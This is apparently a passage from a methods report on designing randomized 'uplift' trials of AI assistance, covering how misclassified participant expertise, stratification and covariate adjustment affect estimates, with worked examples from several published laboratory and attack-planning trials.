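One solution is to compare each expert with themselves. Researchers can give every expert two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI access and one without, and randomize which condition comes first. Years of experience and reasoning ability are then the same in both conditions. The researchers still have to find two well-matched tasks and decide who counts as an expert. What people learn from the model in the first task may also help them in the second. Researchers can use the same design with novices, who also differ enough from one another for it to help.

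The Active Site result also describes novices with above-average reasoning scores. Participants averaged about 115 on a scale where the general population averages 100, which places a typical participant above roughly 84% of people. If reasoning helps people learn cell culture, a group with average scores would probably succeed less often in both arms, even under the same limit on laboratory experience.

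## What happens when participants are placed in the wrong tier

Every method of sorting participants by expertise puts some people in the wrong tier. Random assignment still keeps the comparison between the arms fair, but each tier's result then covers people with different levels of expertise, and it can differ a good deal from the result for those who belong in that tier.

### Why misclassification narrows the gap between tiers

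Suppose researchers label each participant as a novice or as experienced, and some labels are wrong. If wrong labels are equally common in both arms, then both arms of a labeled tier contain the same mixture, apart from chance differences. The uplift that researchers measure in that tier is an average of the true tiers' uplifts, weighted by who is really in it:

*measured uplift = share of true novices × novices' uplift + share of experienced people × experienced people's uplift*

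Let N be the true uplift of novices and E the true uplift of experienced people. Let *a* be the share of labeled experienced people who really are experienced, and *b* the share of labeled novices who really are novices. The labeled experienced tier shows an uplift of N + *a*(E − N), and the labeled novice tier shows N + (1 − *b*)(E − N). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between the tiers:

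*measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)*

With perfect labels, the multiplier is 1. If researchers assigned labels by coin toss, *a* and *b* would add up to 1 and the gap would be zero.

Suppose that 300 people in a pool of 1,000 are experienced and the rest are novices. A screening test correctly identifies 70% of the experienced people (a sensitivity of 0.7) and 90% of the novices (a specificity of 0.9). Suppose also that AI access raises the success rate by 5 percentage points among true novices and by 15 points among truly experienced people.

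| Labeled tier | True novices | Experienced people | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (720 people) | 630 (87.5%) | 90 (12.5%) | 0.875 × 5 + 0.125 × 15 = 6.25 points |
| Experienced (280 people) | 70 (25%) | 210 (75%) | 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 15 = 12.5 points |

The true gap of 10 points appears as 6.25 points because it is multiplied by 0.75 + 0.875 − 1, or 0.625. The average uplift across all 1,000 people is 8 points whichever labels the researchers use.

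The multiplier depends on the share of experienced people in the pool as well as the test. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were experienced, the same test would place 35 of them in the "experienced" tier, along with 95 novices. Only about a quarter of that tier would be experienced, and the 10-point gap would be measured as about 2.5 points.

A large medical trial shows the same pattern. Godolphin, Hepburn and colleagues (2018), in *Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry*, reanalyzed a drug trial with 4,011 stroke patients. They compared the hospital doctors' diagnoses with final diagnoses that drew on a central review of brain scans. The two agreed for 98% of patients, and using one instead of the other made no practical difference.

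They then simulated more mistakes, at the same rate in both arms. Even with 20 times the real level of misclassification, the estimate of the drug's overall effect barely changed. The estimates for different types of stroke were less robust. The researchers altered the data so that the drug helped patients whose strokes came from a blocked blood vessel and harmed those whose strokes came from bleeding. With accurate diagnoses, the drug raised the odds of a worse outcome in the bleeding group by 34%, but with 20 times the misclassification, the apparent increase was 8%. The median p-value for the difference between stroke types rose from 0.009 to 0.25, so a typical analysis would have missed the difference.

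The mistakes affected the bleeding group more because it was smaller. It had 623 patients, compared with 3,338 in the blocked-vessel group, so misclassifying even a small fraction of the blocked-vessel patients could make them a large share of the bleeding group. In an uplift trial that recruits mostly novices, misclassified novices could likewise make up a large share of the expert group.

Godolphin and colleagues regard such high error rates as unlikely in stroke trials. They are more plausible for expertise, which a scan can't detect. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 in the real trial. With ten times the errors, kappa was 0.46 and the median p-value was already 0.11. The invented screening test above has a kappa of about 0.61, although its sensitivity and specificity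 look respectable.

### Hidden experience when success is rare

A few experienced participants can badly distort a trial's results for novices if true novices rarely succeed. Suppose AI access raises the success rate from 2% to 6% for novices and from 40% to 45% for experienced people, and 5% of the participants recruited as novices are actually experienced.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
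|---|---|---|---|---|
| True novices | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Experienced people | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.1 |
| The trial's "novices" | 3.9% | 7.95% | 4.05 points | 2.0 |

AI access triples the success rate of true novices, but the reported rate would only double. Experienced people make up only one in twenty participants but account for just over half of the control arm's successes (2 of the 3.9 percentage points), so the ratio reflects them about as much as it reflects novices. The difference in percentage points hardly changes, because it weights each group by its size and AI access raises both groups' success rates by similar amounts.

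Experienced participants misclassified as novices can also make AI access appear to help novices when it doesn't. If access did nothing for true novices but raised experienced people's success rate from 40% to 60%, the measured success rate of the novice group in the same trial would rise from 3.9% to 4.9%. A reader might conclude that the model made novices about a quarter more likely to succeed.

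Placing just two participants in the wrong tier could change whether AI access appeared to help or hinder in the Active Site trial, because only four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed its core sequence. Suppose two of these nine had far more laboratory experience than the rules allowed. Excluding them would raise the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.28 if both were in the control arm, or lower it to 0.41 if both were in the AI arm. Both figures lie within the published confidence interval, so neither would settle whether AI access helped.

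There is no evidence that any of the nine hid their experience, and the low completion rates suggest that few participants could already do the work. Researchers looking for hidden experience would have to check every participant. Checking only those who succeeded would remove experienced people's successes but leave their failures in the data, which would make novices look less capable than they are.

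### Errors that depend on the arm

The arithmetic so far holds only if wrong labels are equally common in both arms. They may not be if researchers ask participants about their experience after some have started using AI.

Suppose each arm has 70 true novices and 30 experienced people, and AI access doesn't affect whether anyone succeeds. In each arm, seven of the novices and 15 of the experienced people succeed. Two weeks into the trial, the researchers ask participants how experienced they are. Everyone in the control arm answers accurately, but 20 novices in the AI arm now feel experienced after working with the model and say that they are. These 20 include the seven who will succeed, because their early progress has made them confident.

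| Labeled tier | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 7 of 70 (10%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | −10 points |
| Experienced | 15 of 30 (50%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | −6 points |
| Everyone | 22 of 100 (22%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 0 points |

AI access had no effect, but it appears harmful in both tiers because the successful novices have left the novice tier and the 20 newcomers have lowered the experienced tier's success rate. The example is extreme, but it shows that such errors can create apparent effects as well as dilute real ones. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because the same error would recur in a larger sample.

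*Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review which found that clinical trials can exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes when people know which treatment a patient received. Participants in an uplift trial always know whether they have an AI model, so if they report their prior experience after assignment, their answers could be biased in the same way.

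The Active Site trial may contain an example. In cell culture, AI access appeared to help less among people who reported more prior experience with AI models. Each additional standard deviation of reported experience multiplied the odds ratio for AI access by 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval (0.28 to 1.16) includes no change. If Hong and colleagues asked about prior experience in the fifth-session survey, people in the AI arm had already used the models for four sessions. Some may have counted that use as prior experience, so even a clearer result would have been hard to interpret.

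Excluding participants for poor performance during the trial can cause similar problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends knowledge tests to screen out unqualified participants, but warns that AI tools may mask participants' quality. If researchers drop everyone who fails a check halfway through an expert trial, weak participants in the AI arm may pass with the model's help while equally weak ones in the control arm fail. The remaining control participants would then be stronger than those in the AI arm, which would make the model look less useful. Researchers can avoid this by running the check before they assign participants to arms.

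### Noise in continuous scores

Many trials record expertise as a score instead of a tier. Researchers can then estimate an interaction, which here means how much uplift changes with each additional point of expertise. Random error in the score weakens this estimate too. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves the result for a randomized experiment in which the effect changes steadily with the true score and the error is unrelated to that score, the arm and the outcome:

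*measured interaction = true interaction × reliability of the score*

Suppose uplift really rises by 2 percentage points for each additional point on a test. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, researchers would expect to measure a rise of 1.6 percentage points. If its reliability is 0.5, which is plausible among novices alone, they would expect a rise of 1 percentage point. According to the paper, the formula doesn't cover errors that differ between the trial arms, which can bias the result in other ways.

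The estimated relationship between expertise and uplift is weaker than the true one because people with high scores were lucky on average, and people with low scores were unlucky. Their true expertise differs by less than their scores do, so a one-point difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in uplift than a one-point difference in true expertise would.

Noise in the expertise score doesn't affect the estimate of overall uplift in the same way. *Restricted mean survival time estimate using covariate adjusted pseudovalue regression* (2022) shows that in a large randomized study, random error in a baseline measure leaves the estimated treatment effect almost unbiased. A trial can therefore safely adjust for a noisy expertise score when it tests whether the model helped participants on average.

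Random assignment does not protect against bias from mismeasured expertise when researchers compare people within one arm. Suppose they ask whether heavy users of the model did better than light users, and adjust for expertise because experts may use it differently. Adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of the difference in expertise. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) explains that such errors can bias an estimated effect in either direction.

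A correction can add little when the data are weak, as in the Active Site trial. In cell culture, the odds ratio for AI access was 0.68 times as large for each additional standard deviation of biology experience, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 1.36. The estimate suggests that AI access helped more experienced participants less, but the data are also consistent with no difference or with AI access helping them more.

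Suppose the survey's reliability was 0.5. Because noise also widens the spread of scores, an effect measured per standard deviation shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability, about 0.71. Dividing the logarithms of the published figures by 0.71 gives a corrected estimate of roughly 0.58, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.54. The corrected estimate is further from 1 than the published one, but its interval is wider and still includes 1.

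### What a median split loses

Researchers often split participants into two tiers at the median score. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that dividing continuous measures at one or more cutpoints is common in subgroup analysis. The result is easy to present, but it treats someone just above the median the same as the top scorer and differently from someone just below the median.

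Splitting participants into two tiers at the median score loses considerable information. If scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation between score and tier is about 0.80. The square of that correlation, 0.64, is the share of the information about a steady trend that survives the split. Splitting 153 participants this way therefore loses about as much information as discarding 55 of them. The split loses nothing if uplift jumps at the median and is flat on either side, but researchers would rarely have a reason to expect that.

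A median split would be especially awkward for the Active Site biology survey because the median total score was only 3 or 4, depending on the arm. The split would put someone with a little pipetting practice in the "experienced" half with the few participants who scored above 10.

When participants are split into two tiers at the median score, measurement error puts some of them in the wrong tier. If scores are normally distributed, about 15% of participants are misplaced at a reliability of 0.8, and 25% at a reliability of 0.5. Most of those misplaced are close to the median, where a small error is enough to change their tier.

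The multiplier *a* + *b* − 1 is correct only if misclassified people have the same average uplift as everyone else in their true tier. With 15% of each half in the wrong tier, the formula gives a gap of about 70% of its true size. If uplift rises steadily with expertise, the gap only shrinks to about 89%, because the misplaced people are borderline cases whose uplift is close to average. The formula is more accurate when misclassification is unrelated to skill within a tier, as it may be when experts hide their experience to get a paid place.

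### Correcting the estimates

To correct for misclassification, researchers need to know how often it occurs. The best way to find out is to measure the expertise of some participants again with a much better method. For this verified subsample, they can choose people at random from each labeled tier, give them a supervised bench test, check their employment records and call their references. The proportion of people labeled "novice" in the subsample who turn out to be novices estimates *b*, and the corresponding proportion for those labeled "experienced" estimates *a*.

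Researchers should verify participants' tiers before assignment and must not rely on the original label to do so. In the stroke trial, the hospital doctors and central reviewers initially agreed on only 79% of diagnoses. The 98% agreement came from comparing the doctors' diagnoses with final diagnoses that took them into account. In an uplift trial, interviewers who have already read an applicant's questionnaire might confirm its mistakes.

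Small subsamples also give imprecise estimates of the error rate. If researchers verify 40 participants labeled as novices and find that five are experienced, the estimated error rate is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 26%.

Researchers can then arrange the proportions in a misclassification matrix, a table showing who is really in each labeled tier. In the example with 1,000 people, the matrix is:

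| Labeled tier | Truly novice | Truly experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Experienced | 25% | 75% |

The measured uplift is 6.25 points for participants labeled as novices and 12.5 points for those labeled as experienced. The researchers divide the measured gap of 6.25 points by 0.625 to recover the true gap of 10 points. The labeled novices' uplift is too high by 12.5% of the true gap, or 1.25 points, so the corrected uplift for novices is 5 points. The labeled experienced participants' uplift is too low by 25% of the true gap, or 2.5 points, so the corrected uplift for experienced participants is 15 points.

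This correction is valid only if error rates are the same in both arms and misclassified people are typical of their true tier. If uplift rises steadily with expertise and the errors come from noise around a median split, the correction would exaggerate the gap between tiers, by about a quarter at a reliability of 0.8.

The correction also magnifies chance error. Dividing by 0.625 multiplies both the gap and its margin of error by 1.6, so a gap of 6.25 points with a margin of 8 becomes a gap of 10 with a margin of 12.8. If the original gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, the corrected one is too. Uncertainty about the error rates widens the margin further.

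Trials that measure how long patients survive need a more elaborate method, because the usual measure of effect in a mixed group isn't a simple average of the effects in its subgroups. *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data* (Wan, Titman and Jaki, 2017) describes one. The method starts with a guess at the treatment effects and calculates the probability that each patient truly belongs to each group, given the patient's test result and survival. It then re-estimates the effects using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. An uplift trial that records how long participants take to complete a task could use the same approach.

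The method requires researchers to know the test's sensitivity and specificity. In simulations that met this requirement, it removed most of the bias but did not recover the precision lost to misclassification. With 30% of patients in the smaller group and 500 patients in each arm, the chance of detecting a modest difference between the groups was 43% with a perfect test and 17% when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. The corrected estimates varied about 75% more than those from a perfect test, so matching the perfect test's precision would take roughly three times as many patients. When there was no true difference, the method wrongly found one in about 5% of simulations, which is the intended rate.

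Regression calibration is the usual correction for continuous scores. It has four steps:

1. Measure expertise more accurately in a verified subsample.
2. Use that subsample to work out how well the ordinary score predicts the better one.
3. Replace every participant's ordinary score with the predicted one.
4. Estimate the interaction with the predicted scores, and widen its confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in the prediction.

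Suppose participants average 8 points on a test with a reliability of 0.5. Someone who scores 12 has probably been lucky, and their predicted true score is 10. Someone who scores 4 has a predicted true score of 6. Using predicted scores instead of observed ones halves the spread, which doubles the estimated change in uplift per point and reverses the shrinkage that measurement error caused in that estimate.

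Regression calibration assumes that the subsample resembles the other participants and that the ordinary score has the same kind of error in both arms. It is exact for simple linear models and approximate for odds ratios. If researchers have no better measure, they can use a reliability estimate from two versions of the test. This estimate accounts for chance variation in scores but not for a consistent flaw in the test.

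### When the error rates are unknown

Researchers who can't verify any participant's tier can still run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation across a range of plausible error rates. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) describes earlier work that does this for noisy scores by trying different values for the error variance.

The trial with rare successes shows why a range is more informative than a single correction. Its "novices" succeeded 3.9% of the time without AI and 7.95% with it. Suppose the researchers know from other studies that experienced people succeed 40% of the time without AI and 45% with it, but don't know how many were misclassified as novices. For each possible share of experienced people, they can estimate the true novices' success rates by subtracting the experienced people's expected contribution from each observed rate and dividing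 by the share of true novices.

| Assumed share of experienced people | Novices' success without AI | Novices' success with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 7.95% | 4.05 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 4.03 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.00 | 3.0 |
| 7% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 3.98 | 4.4 |
| 9% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 3.96 | 13.0 |

The difference stays close to 4 points, while the ratio rises from 2 to 13. A company that doesn't know exactly how many experienced people took part could still rely on the difference, but it could not responsibly report a single ratio. The difference is stable here because AI access adds a similar number of points in both groups. If it added 20 points for experienced people, the difference would also depend on their share of participants.

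The value of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range of misclassification rates it tests. Researchers should choose that range before they see the results and justify it with evidence, such as how many applicants changed their answers when asked again. They should also report how much misclassification would overturn their conclusion, so that readers who doubt the range can judge for themselves. If researchers exclude people whose experience looks doubtful, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises reporting the results with and without them.

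## Random assignment and analysis that take skill into account

Chance imbalances in skill are a particular problem in small trials. Suppose three of ten participants have laboratory skill that nobody knows about, and researchers randomly assign five people to each arm. All three skilled people will be in the same arm in 42 of the 252 possible assignments, or 1 in 6. If they are all in the AI arm, the model will look more useful than it is, and if they are all in the control arm, their skill may hide a real benefit.

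Larger trials reduce the risk of an uneven split in skill between arms but don't eliminate it. If 30 of 100 participants are skilled, each arm will usually get between 11 and 19 of them. If one arm gets 19 and the other 11, and skilled people's success rate is 40 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the uneven split shifts the difference between the arms by 6.4 percentage points.

### The Los Alamos pilot

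Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided their ten Los Alamos participants into two arms of five. They describe no skill test or stratification. Over about three days, participants had to put a plasmid into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, and get them to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. The AI arm could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the control arm could use only the internet. Participants worked separately and could try twice. The researchers checked the samples for proinsulin.

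| Result | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one on the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text mentions only one additional control participant who succeeded on the second attempt, but its results table shows two, which fits the total of three.

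The AI arm did better in every row, but the evidence is very weak. If AI access made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed on their first attempt anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI arm about 26% of the time. The corresponding figure is 50% for each of the last two rows. If one successful person in the AI arm had swapped places with an unsuccessful control participant, and both had performed the same, the first-attempt result would have been a 2–2 tie.

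Expert help also complicated the comparison. Specialists assisted participants who got stuck and gave brief guidance before second attempts. Four control participants needed a second attempt, compared with two in the AI arm, so the control arm may have received more help, which would narrow the final gap. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift well, because most control participants eventually completed it. However, the help makes it hard to know how they would have done alone.

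Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant findings. They argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests at all, partly because participants vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed observation, which produced useful findings. For example, some participants lost time reading o1's long replies, and in earlier sessions a version of ChatGPT with voice and video told volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist.

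Observation can show how a model helps or misleads people, but a company deciding on safeguards also needs an estimate of how much the model helps. Variation between participants is a reason to measure them better and recruit more of them. Recording each participant's background, as the researchers themselves advise, would be a start.

### Stratified randomization step by step

In stratified randomization, researchers group participants by skill and assign them to arms separately within each group, or stratum. It has four steps:

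1. Measure everyone's skill before assignment, under the same conditions.
2. Divide participants into a few strata, using cutoffs chosen in advance.
3. For each stratum, prepare a list of assignments in shuffled blocks. A block of four contains two AI places and two control places, in one of six possible orders.
4. Give each new participant the next place on the list for their stratum.

Suppose 12 of 40 participants have some hands-on experience and 28 have none. With blocks of four, each arm gets exactly six experienced people and 14 inexperienced ones. If recruitment stops partway through a block, the arms differ by at most two people in that block's stratum. In the ten-person example, the three skilled people would form one stratum and always split two to one.

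Staff who recruit participants should not see the assignment list. Someone who knows the first three assignments in a block of four can work out the last one, and could hold back a promising applicant until the next place is in the AI arm. Researchers can prevent this by varying the block size and having an independent person keep the list. If everyone enrolls before assignment begins, researchers can skip the blocks, shuffle the names in each stratum, and assign half to each arm.

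Using too many strata can undo the balance that stratification is meant to create. If researchers divide 40 people into 16 strata, each has only two or three people on average, so most blocks remain incomplete and the leftover imbalances can add up. Two to four strata are usually enough for a small trial.

The best trait to stratify on is the one that best predicts performance. For cell culture in the Active Site trial, a reasoning test given before assignment would probably have been a better basis for strata than the biology survey, which didn't predict success.

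### Alternatives for small trials

Minimization suits trials in which people enroll over several weeks and more than two or three traits matter. Researchers assign each new participant to the arm that would leave the two arms more alike. Suppose the AI arm has six people with hands-on experience and the control arm has four, while each has five people who are fluent with AI. The next participant has both traits. Joining the AI arm would leave gaps of three and one, a total of four. Joining the control arm would leave gaps of one and one, a total of two, so the participant should go there. Researchers usually follow this rule only with a high probability, such as 80%, so that staff can't predict the next assignment.

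For matched pairs, researchers rank everyone by skill, pair neighbors in the ranking, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the model. This balances a single score very closely, but everyone has to enroll before anyone is assigned. Pairing also limits how low the P value can go in a tiny trial. Ten people form five pairs, which allow only 32 possible assignments. If the person with AI access did better in every pair, the one-sided P value from comparing those assignments could still be no lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. An unrestricted split into two groups of five allows 252 assignments, so the minimum is 1/252, or about 0.004.

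Dropout is another problem for matched pairs. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. If researchers had formed 76 pairs and people had dropped out at random, about 23 pairs would have lost at least one member. Counting dropouts as failures, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis, would keep those pairs intact.

A trial needs the fewest participants when each person works both with and without the model. If people's results on the two tasks correlate at 0.5, this design needs about a quarter as many people as a two-arm trial for the same precision, although each person does twice the work. It suits short written or computer tasks but would not suit eight weeks of laboratory work, because someone who has learned to keep cells alive with a model's help can't unlearn it before working without the model.

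One part of Amazon's trial had the same problem as Meta's hacking trial, because everyone used the model second. Gupta and colleagues had one group write an attack plan for six hours without the model, then revise it for four hours with the model on a second day. They measured the model's contribution to revision by comparing the two versions. But most people could probably improve a plan with four more hours and a fresh look. Randomizing the order would not have worked, because nobody can revise a plan before writing it. The researchers could have asked some participants to revise their plans without the model on the second day.

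| Method | When it suits a small trial | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified randomization | One or two traits matter most | Fails with too many strata |
| Minimization | People enroll gradually and several traits matter | Needs a calculation for every new participant |
| Matched pairs | Everyone enrolls first and one score predicts performance well | Dropouts break pairs |
| Both conditions for each person | Tasks are short and teach little that helps with the next one | Learning and fatigue carry over |

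### Assignment in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues stratified their assignment by whether participants preferred the morning or afternoon session, rather than by skill. Their reasons were entirely logistical, since the arms worked in separate spaces and each session needed enough workstations. The statistician assigned all 153 people in one batch using random numbers published by a US government service. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the draw.

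Stratifying by session did not balance education between the arms. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 3 of the 76 people in the control arm (3.9%) and 12 of the 77 in the AI arm (15.6%). Master's degrees were more evenly split, with four in the control arm and three in the AI arm.

The imbalance can't account for the AI arm's whole lead in cell culture, where its success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher. The shift that an imbalance causes is roughly the difference between the arms multiplied by the trait's effect on success:

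*shift = difference in the share of people with the trait × difference in success rate that goes with it*

The share of participants with a bachelor's degree is 11.6 points higher in the AI arm. If these participants were 30 points more likely to succeed than the others, the imbalance would add about 3.5 points to the AI arm's lead. Even the largest possible advantage, 100 points, would add only 11.6 points.

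For the core sequence, the AI arm did slightly worse despite having more graduates. If graduates were 20 percentage points more likely to complete it, correcting for the imbalance would change the estimated uplift from minus 1.4 points to about minus 3.7. The correction could reveal a benefit only if graduates did worse than other participants. The paper doesn't report success rates by degree, so readers can't tell which way the correction would go.

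Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.256 for the difference in education. This balance test measures how often random assignment would produce a difference at least that large, so it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The researchers know that they assigned people randomly, so even a tiny P value would indicate only an unlucky draw, unless someone had interfered with the assignment.

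The P value also depends on how researchers group the categories. The reported value comes from one test across all levels of education. The same kind of test gives about 0.03 for bachelor's degrees alone and about 0.11 for bachelor's and master's degrees combined. The 0.03 is misleadingly low because it comes from choosing the most uneven category after seeing the data. None of the three values measures whether graduates are better at laboratory work.

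Even a small difference between the arms can matter if the trait strongly predicts success. Among the 127 people who took the reasoning test, the control arm averaged 115.5 and the AI arm 114.4. Given how well reasoning predicted success in cell culture, this gap would raise the control arm's odds of success by about 6%, a small disadvantage for the AI arm.

Hong and colleagues' confidence intervals already allow for chance differences between groups, so the imbalance in degrees doesn't invalidate their results. Adjusting for a good baseline measure could still have made the estimates more precise.

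### How Amazon balanced prior AI experience

Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they tried to even out prior AI experience across their three groups, or report how closely the groups matched. If they randomly assigned people within each level of experience, they used stratified randomization. If staff placed people by hand until the proportions looked right, the groups could differ in other ways, such as motivation or confidence, that random assignment tends to balance.

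Random assignment can also stop being balanced if people drop out. In the radiological part, the only one where the researchers found material uplift, 35 people who had used the model from the start produced usable plans, compared with 43 and 42 in the other groups. If the group of 35 lost more of its weaker participants than the others did, its plans would look better than they should. The groups may instead have started at different sizes, but readers can't check because the paper doesn't say how many people were originally assigned to each.

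### Adjusting for skill in the analysis

Covariate adjustment uses a baseline score in the analysis, whether or not researchers also used it for assignment. For an outcome measured on a continuous scale, such as a grade for a written plan, the usual model is:

*outcome = constant + uplift × AI access + slope × baseline score + error*

Here, AI access is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. In effect, researchers compare each person's result with what their baseline score would predict. If the AI arm happens to contain more skilled people, their skill accounts for part of that arm's higher scores in the model.

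The gain in precision depends on *r*, the correlation between the baseline score and the outcome within each arm. In a reasonably large trial:

*variance of adjusted estimate ≈ (1 − r²) × variance of unadjusted estimate*

| Correlation between baseline score and outcome | Variance remaining | Participants saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% |

If baseline skill scores have a correlation of 0.5 with trial outcomes, a trial with 150 people that adjusts for those scores is about as precise as an unadjusted trial with 200. The reduction in sample size grows quickly with the correlation, so a practical test that closely resembles the trial's tasks can reduce the number of participants needed much more than a general questionnaire. The gain is smaller in very small trials, because researchers also have to estimate the slope relating scores to outcomes.

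Subtracting the baseline score from the final score can make the estimate less precise. If the two scores have the same spread and their correlation is *r*, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − *r*) times the variance of the final score. When *r* is 0.3, this multiplier is 1.4, so the trial would need 40% more people than if the researchers had ignored the baseline score. Covariate adjustment avoids this problem because it estimates how much weight to give the baseline score.

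Researchers should choose the baseline measures before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several and report the one that produces the most striking uplift.

### When the outcome is success or failure

Laboratory trials often record only whether someone succeeded, and researchers usually analyze such outcomes with logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios. Adjustment can change an odds ratio even when the arms are perfectly balanced. Suppose half of each arm consists of novices and half of experienced people:

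| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| Experienced people | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.4 |

AI access multiplies the odds of success by four within each skill group but by 3.4 overall. Both figures are correct, because the first compares people of the same skill and the second compares everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. A reader who compared an adjusted odds ratio from one trial with an unadjusted one from another could therefore see a difference between AI models that doesn't exist.

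The difference in percentage points avoids this problem. To adjust it for baseline skill, researchers fit a logistic regression that includes baseline skill, then use the regression to predict each participant's chance of success with and without AI access. The adjusted uplift is the average predicted chance with access minus the average without access.

Adjusting for skill usually helps less when success is rare. Suppose 5% of participants succeed overall, and researchers can identify a tenth of participants who succeed 30% of the time, while the rest succeed about 2% of the time. Group membership would still explain only about 15% of the variance in success. In the Active Site trial, nine people completed the core sequence, too few for a stable regression with several baseline measures. Adjustment was more feasible for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded.

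Researchers who stratify their assignment should also include the strata in the analysis. Stratification makes the arms more alike than simple randomization would, so leaving the strata out overstates the uncertainty. In the example above, skill accounts for about 10% of the variance within each arm, so leaving them out would make the margin of error about 5% too wide. Researchers can use the standard method of comparing the arms within each stratum and combining the results.

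Hong and colleagues describe their main test without mentioning the morning and afternoon strata. If the test ignored the strata, it probably lost little statistical power, because preferring the morning is unlikely to predict laboratory success. The loss would have been larger if they had stratified by a strong predictor.

### Strata that rely on an imperfect measure

Stratifying by an inaccurate skill measure doesn't bias the estimate of average uplift, because assignment within each stratum is still random. If the measure were pure noise, stratifying would give roughly the same result as simple randomization.

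Stratification helps less when the screening test misses skilled people. In the ten-person example, suppose the test flags four people as skilled, and researchers split the flagged and unflagged groups evenly between the arms. If the four include all three skilled people and one lucky guesser, the skilled people always split two to one. If the four include only two of the skilled people, the chance that all three land in the same arm is 1 in 6, the same as without stratification.

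Covariate adjustment reduces the number of participants a trial needs, in proportion to the reliability of the baseline score. If true expertise correlates with the outcome at 0.7, a perfect measure would reduce the number by 49%, and a test with a reliability of 0.5 would reduce it by about 25%. The smaller reduction may still justify a half-hour test, particularly in a trial that pays each participant for weeks of work.

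### Published guidance

Gupta and colleagues report that RAND's 2025 paper on randomized trials of human–AI performance lists participant recruitment, realistic tasks and statistical power as key challenges. Balancing groups by skill and adjusting for it in the analysis increase statistical power by making estimates more precise without adding participants, but they don't make volunteers more like real attackers. In a related 2026 study, researchers interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The difficulties the study documents include uneven AI literacy among participants, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

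*Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, recommends measuring domain expertise and AI literacy before random assignment. Trials with fewer than 500 people should then assign participants in blocks within strata. Reports should state which software and random seed the researchers used, who assigned participants and when, and how the assignment was concealed from recruiters. They should also show how well the arms matched.

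For the baseline, the paper recommends collecting participants' own reports of their expertise and their scores on a task, with a time stamp on each. Researchers can use the task score to form strata, adjust the results, or both. The paper also recommends reporting whether adjusting for different baseline measures changes the result.

Good baseline measures matter even more under the paper's statistical standards. The paper suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and requiring a P value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI access causes. At that threshold, a two-arm trial needs about 333 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. Adjusting for a baseline score that correlates with the outcome at 0.5 reduces this to about 250, still well above the 153 participants in the Active Site trial. A trial the size of the Los Alamos pilot could not reach a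 P value below 0.005 in a two-sided test even if everyone in the AI arm succeeded and everyone in the control arm failed.

The guidelines draw on long experience with trials in medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has tested whether following this set improves uplift trials. The case is strongest for measuring skill before assignment, since it takes few resources and researchers can't go back and do it later. The rule for trials under 500 people requires more judgment. Blocks are unnecessary if everyone enrolls at once, and with 20 participants, matched pairs may work better than separate strata for expertise and AI literacy.

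## How sorting participants by expertise changes the estimated uplift

A trial that recruits participants from several skill tiers can report an uplift for each tier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the average effect in a whole trial from conditional average treatment effects, which describe subgroups or individuals. The uplift in a skill tier is a conditional effect. Two tiers may show different uplifts because the model helps one kind of person more than the other, but several other things can produce the same pattern.

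### OpenAI's experts and students

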